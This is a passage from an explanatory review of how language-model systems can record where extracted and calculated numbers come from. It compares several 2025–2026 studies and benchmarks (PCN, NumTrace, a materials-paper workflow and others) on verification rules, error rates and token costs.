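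This also prevents arithmetic errors, but the model can still choose the wrong numbers or formula. In the two-dose example, it could still use an unweighted average and the program would return 58, though a reader would see the mistake in the recorded formula.

The program also has to restrict what a formula may contain. Otherwise a model could write 42 − 25 without linking either number to the source, or add a number of its own. The program can require a quotation from the source for every operand except a short list of allowed constants, such as the 100 in a percentage.

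*Value-level data provenance in an electronic laboratory notebook* (Penkov and Shen, 2026) describes a notebook for a materials laboratory that stores each value with its origin. The origin is either the file the value was read from and the version of the program that read it, or the formula and inputs the server used to calculate it. Software can later reread the files and flag any number that no longer matches.

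They added these records after tracing eight studies in an earlier version of the notebook. In six of them, people had typed in 26 values, of which 13 matched what the software read from the attached files, four differed, and nine had no counterpart. One entry gave the thickness of a coating as 319.4 metres. The AI agents that recorded the other two studies named the source file for every number they reported, but only in free text. They entered no results in the table of values, so a program had nothing to check.

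Agents also recorded two later studies with the new fields, and the software could verify the origin of every stored value. This was a small test by the notebook's own developers, but it suggests that agents will fill in structured records if the software has a place for them.

### Text, equations and figures in materials papers

*From Papers to Property Tables* (Rameshbabu, Luo et al., 2026) describes a workflow that labels each value by how the model obtained it. The workflow used Gemini 3 Pro to extract 37 fields per experiment from 30 articles on spall strength, the tension at which a shocked metal breaks apart internally. The model first looks for a value in the text and tables, then tries to calculate it with an equation, and reads it from a figure only if both fail. An evidence log records what it used.

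| Tier | Example from the evidence log | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Text or table | The column "Impact velocity, m/s" | 94.93% |
| Calculation | *B* = *ρC*², with *ρ* = 10,472 kg/m³ and *C* = 3,140 m/s | 92.04% |
| Figure | Filled circles in a plot against temperature, for samples about 2 mm thick | 83.49% |

The second entry records a metal's bulk modulus (its resistance to compression), calculated from its density and the speed of sound in it. Anyone can redo the calculation: 10,472 × 3,140² is about 103 billion pascals.

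Gartlehner's prompt left it unclear whether the model should report a calculated number or "not reported". This workflow's prompt requires a calculation whenever the article prints the inputs but not the result. The model therefore calculated many of the values, 1,918 of the 11,967 that the researchers evaluated (16%). Without the labels, these calculations would have been undisclosed.

The results also provide an error rate per calculation, which the six systematic reviews lacked. About 8% of the calculated values were wrong, compared with 5% of those from text and tables. Some of these errors came from misread operands. In one case, the model read a velocity of 48 m/s from a graph although the article's table gave 54, so the stress it calculated was 11% too low. Others may have been arithmetic errors, because Gemini did the calculations itself instead of passing the formulas to a program.

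The labels also matter to people who later analyse the data. The workflow can use the same equation to calculate spall strength from the pullback velocity (a drop in the speed of the metal's surface) or the velocity from the strength. Someone who plotted one against the other without knowing that some values were calculated might find a strong relationship that the equation had created.

If an article's printed value differs from the calculated one by more than a set tolerance, the workflow logs both values and flags the entry for review. In the two-dose example, this could alert a reviewer that the calculated mean of 61 differs from the article's adjusted mean of 59.7.

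Models can still differ in when they calculate. Rameshbabu and colleagues gave the same prompt to Claude Opus 4.5, which agreed with Gemini on 85.54% of the calculated fields. For one article, Gemini calculated the pullback velocity and Claude left it out.

### Separate fields for company accounts

US companies file their accounts in XBRL, a format that tags each number with its accounting concept, period and unit, and can specify which numbers should add up to which totals. *FinAuditing* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used filings with known errors to test 13 models. In one task, the model had to return both the value the company reported and the value it should have reported according to the filing's own rules. If a company reported $100 million in cash but the components added up to $95 million, the model should enter 100 as the extracted value and 95 as the calculated value.

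The separate fields prevent confusion between extracted and calculated numbers and let researchers count extraction and calculation errors separately. But the form has no fields for operands or a formula, so when a calculated value is wrong, researchers can't tell why from the form. The model also has to enter 0 when it can't find or calculate a number, so a company that reported zero looks the same as one that reported nothing. A separate status field would distinguish the two.

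The best model got only 13.86% of the answers right. For most models, calculation errors made up 70–83% of the failures and extraction errors about 10–27%. The scores are a poor guide to current models, because the tested models are old and had to give answers without any explanation. The high share of calculation errors supports letting a program do the arithmetic, although that wouldn't help if the model had chosen the wrong components.

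### Marking only verified numbers

*Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (Solatorio, 2025) proposes marking the numbers that software has verified, rather than those the model calculated, and treating all others as unverified. A database supplies "claims", each with an identifier, a value and a description of what the value refers to. When the model uses one of these values, it must put the number in a tag with the claim's identifier. A separate program then compares the number with the claim and displays the result.

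In one example, the World Bank's database gives the Philippines' economic growth in 2024 as 5.69201612823412%, and the model writes 5.69. The program displays a warning under a rule that requires an exact match, but it would mark the number as verified under a rule that allows rounding to two decimal places. The program adds no mark to a number without a tag.

With this design, a missing label does less harm. If a model leaves the PCN tag off a copied number, a correct number merely looks unverified, whereas leaving the "c" off a calculated number makes it look as though the source stated it.

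PCN can't yet verify derived values, and Solatorio leaves that verification to future work. For example, if the database contains claims for 42 participants, 25 men, and 17 people with headaches, and the model calculates that there were 17 women, PCN can't verify that calculation.

| What the model writes | What the program displays |
|---|---|
| 17 without a tag | No mark |
| 17 with the tag for the number of men | A warning, because the claim's value is 25 |
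| 17 with the tag for the number of people with headaches | A verified mark |

In the first two cases, the program correctly leaves the number unverified, but a reader can't tell a sound subtraction from a made-up number. In the third, it marks the number as verified because it compares only the values, not what they refer to. A reader would have to open the details behind the mark to notice the mistake.

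A loose matching rule can cause the same problem. PCN can allow a margin of error if the model uses a word such as "about". In the two-dose example, a model could calculate a mean of 61, write "about 61" and tag it with the claim for the adjusted mean of 59.7. With a margin of 5%, the program would verify the number.

Solatorio suggests extending PCN to functions of several claims. For the 17, the model would supply a subtraction and the identifiers for 42 and 25, and the program would check the result. This is essentially the five-field record with database claims instead of quotations.

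### Testing the records on 540 financial questions

In *NumTrace*, Zhu, White and colleagues (2026) tested current models with a system that combines quotations, operands and formulas with calculation by code. Their benchmark has 540 questions about 2,163 documents, almost all of them filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Of the questions, 120 concern financial statements, 200 executives' deferred pay, and 220 the shareholdings that investment managers report on Form 13F. The reference answers have 2,306 fields, including 661 derived values and 84 fields whose correct answer is "not reported".

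Each model works through four steps:

1. It writes up to six search queries, and software returns five passages for each.
2. It quotes the lines it needs and indicates whether each number answers the question directly or is only an input to a calculation.
3. It chooses a formula and inputs for each field, and software calculates the result.
4. It writes a short report that cites a record for each number, with an F for a quoted fact or a C for a value from the third step.

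One question was how much debt ExxonMobil had at the end of 2024. Claude Opus 5.5 quoted $4,955 million due within a year and $36,755 million in long-term debt, and supplied the formula *a* + *b*. The software calculated $41,710 million, and Claude reported $41.71 billion, labeled C. GPT-6 Astra reported the same total labeled F, presumably because it found the total stated in the filing. If so, the label depends on which part of a document the model used.

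Each number then gets three verdicts. The value verdict covers whether the digits match the cited number, or whether the formula gives the result. The binding verdict covers whether the number refers to what the model's report says it does. The support verdict covers whether the cited source is authoritative and backs both the number and its meaning.

For example, one question asked how many shares of the games company Take-Two Interactive the Point72 group held at the end of 2022. GPT-6 Astra answered 256, copied correctly from one member firm's filing, but the whole group held 2,854,645. The answer passes on value but fails on binding and support. Zhu and colleagues call this error "right number, wrong account", and also use the term for correct arithmetic on the wrong inputs.

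| | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers scored | 1,454 | 1,347 | 1,568 |
| Passed on value | 99.0% | 98.8% | 95.2% |
| Passed on binding | 93.8% | 94.7% | 84.6% |
| Passed on support | 92.4% | 93.2% | 78.1% |
| Failed at least one check | 110 | 92 | 345 |
| Right number, wrong account | 90 (82% of failures) | 71 (77%) | 233 (68%) |
| Calculated results among these that missed the reference | 39 | 37 | 103 |

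The bottom row adds up to 179 of the 394 "wrong account" errors, or 45%. In these cases, the model copied the inputs correctly and the arithmetic was right, but the result differed from the reference answer. Without them, "wrong account" errors would make up 72%, 62% and 54% of the three models' remaining failures.

DeepSeek made one such error when asked for the three largest holdings of the investment bank Jefferies and how their values had changed over a quarter. It correctly subtracted $1.73 million from $245.26 million and reported a rise of $243.54 million. But those figures were for shares in Alphabet, and the model had left out the largest holding, an S&P 500 index fund that had risen by $70.7 million. Repeating the subtraction would not expose the error, but a reader could find it from the quotations, which name Alphabet.

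Some "wrong account" errors are less serious than the term suggests. For example, GPT-6 Astra correctly wrote that ExxonMobil's debt included $4.89 billion of long-term debt due within one year, but the question asked for all debt due within one year, which includes another $63 million in bank loans. The reference answers also depend on 216 rules, 194 of which the researchers chose themselves. Some calculated results that differ from the reference answers may therefore be reasonable under another definition.

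Questions about the combined holdings of a group of firms made up 11% of the benchmark but accounted for 172 of the 394 errors. In half of those errors, the model gave one firm's holding as the group's total. Only nine groups were available for these questions. On financial statements, "wrong account" errors affected 0.7% to 5.4% of the scored numbers.

The automatic scorer makes mistakes too. An early version passed 70.8% of Claude's numbers on binding. After Zhu and colleagues fixed the scorer, it passed 93.8% on the same answers. A financial analyst then checked 360 numbers from the three models. From this check, the researchers estimate that about 20% of the scorer's binding failures were correct and about 5% of its binding passes were wrong. The analyst also judged 26 of the 31 value failures in the sample to be correct, so the models probably copied and calculated more reliably than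 the table shows. The analyst had seen labels from two language models, which may have influenced some of these judgements.

The scorer also left out 36.8% of the numbers in Claude's reports, 4.3% in GPT's and 20.8% in DeepSeek's, mostly because it had no reference data for the cited source. The results are therefore a poor basis for ranking the models. All three had to keep records, so the benchmark doesn't show how often they would have left calculations undisclosed in an ordinary form.

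### When the record is wrong

A small model may fill in the record badly. *Evaluating a 4B open-weights local LLM for agentic DFT workflows* (Bhandari Sharma, 2026) tested Qwen3-4B, an open model that can run on a laptop. The model extracted the settings of computer simulations from papers on two-dimensional materials. There were 20 settings, and for each one the model had to indicate whether the paper reported it, give the value and quote the supporting sentence.

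Of the 169 numbers in the final data, 95.3% followed from their quotations and about eight did not. In 30 instances (5.7%), the model marked a value as reported but supplied a quotation saying that the authors had not reported it. A program that checks only whether the fields are filled in would miss this contradiction. Authors rarely mention what they leave out, so the model probably wrote these quotations itself. If so, searching the paper for each quotation would catch them.

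The model also entered placeholders such as 0.0, and values memorised in training. For example, it gave the spacing between atoms in a well-known form of carbon for unrelated materials. A check that each number appears in the paper removed 51 values, or 16.4% of those it could test. If a form allows calculation, the check should test the operands instead of the result, because it would otherwise remove a correctly calculated 17.

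Neither check catches a genuine quotation entered in the wrong field. One paper gave the atomic spacing of a compound of silicon and sulphur, but the model recorded it as the spacing of pure silicon. Bhandari Sharma found this error only by manual inspection.

The model was least reliable when it reported that something was missing. An expert labelled 201 items in 25 papers, and only 36.5% of the settings that the model recorded as absent when running on a laptop were really absent. This matters for any form that allows a calculation only if the source doesn't print the number. A model that overlooks the printed number may calculate it and label it as derived. The formula would be correct, but the reader would wrongly conclude that the source doesn't print the number.

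A loose check can also make records look better than they are. *ScientistOne* (Meng, Dalvi Mishra et al., 2026) describes an AI agent that runs experiments and writes papers about them. As it writes, the agent links each sentence that contains a number to a line in the experiment log, and a program then compares the two. Of 639 numbers, 627 matched, and the researchers found at most four real errors among the rest. But the program accepts differences of up to 5%, so it would accept the unweighted mean of 58 in the two-dose example even if the log gave the correct 61.

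### What the records cost

A provenance record takes more tokens than a number. If each record takes roughly 50 to 100 tokens, the 384 values in the knee-surgery test would need about 19,000 to 38,000. In the tests by Kreitner and colleagues, GPT-5 wrote about that many to find five to eleven means at its maximal reasoning setting. A system like NumTrace's uses more tokens because it calls the model four times for each question.

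Finding the source afterwards can take more model calls. *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026) describes how to search a document for a small part that still leads a model to the same answer. One strategy ranks the document's blocks of text by relevance and then repeatedly halves the search range. This takes up to log₂ *m* model calls for *m* blocks, so a document with 64 blocks needs up to six. For 384 values, the first of the search's two phases alone would take up to 2,304 calls. The search may still not show whether a number was calculated, because the model could also answer 17 from a passage that contains only 42 and 25.

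Readers don't need to see all five fields for every number, so a table can show each value with a short mark and keep the full record in a linked file. ScientistOne removes its links to the log from the finished paper. This makes the paper easier to read, but readers can't check the numbers unless they have the records separately.

A mark for calculated numbers also shouldn't determine which numbers people check. In the materials workflow, about 150 calculated values and about 500 values from text and tables were wrong. The second group had more errors because it contained five times as many values. A reviewer who checked only the calculated values would have missed most of the errors.
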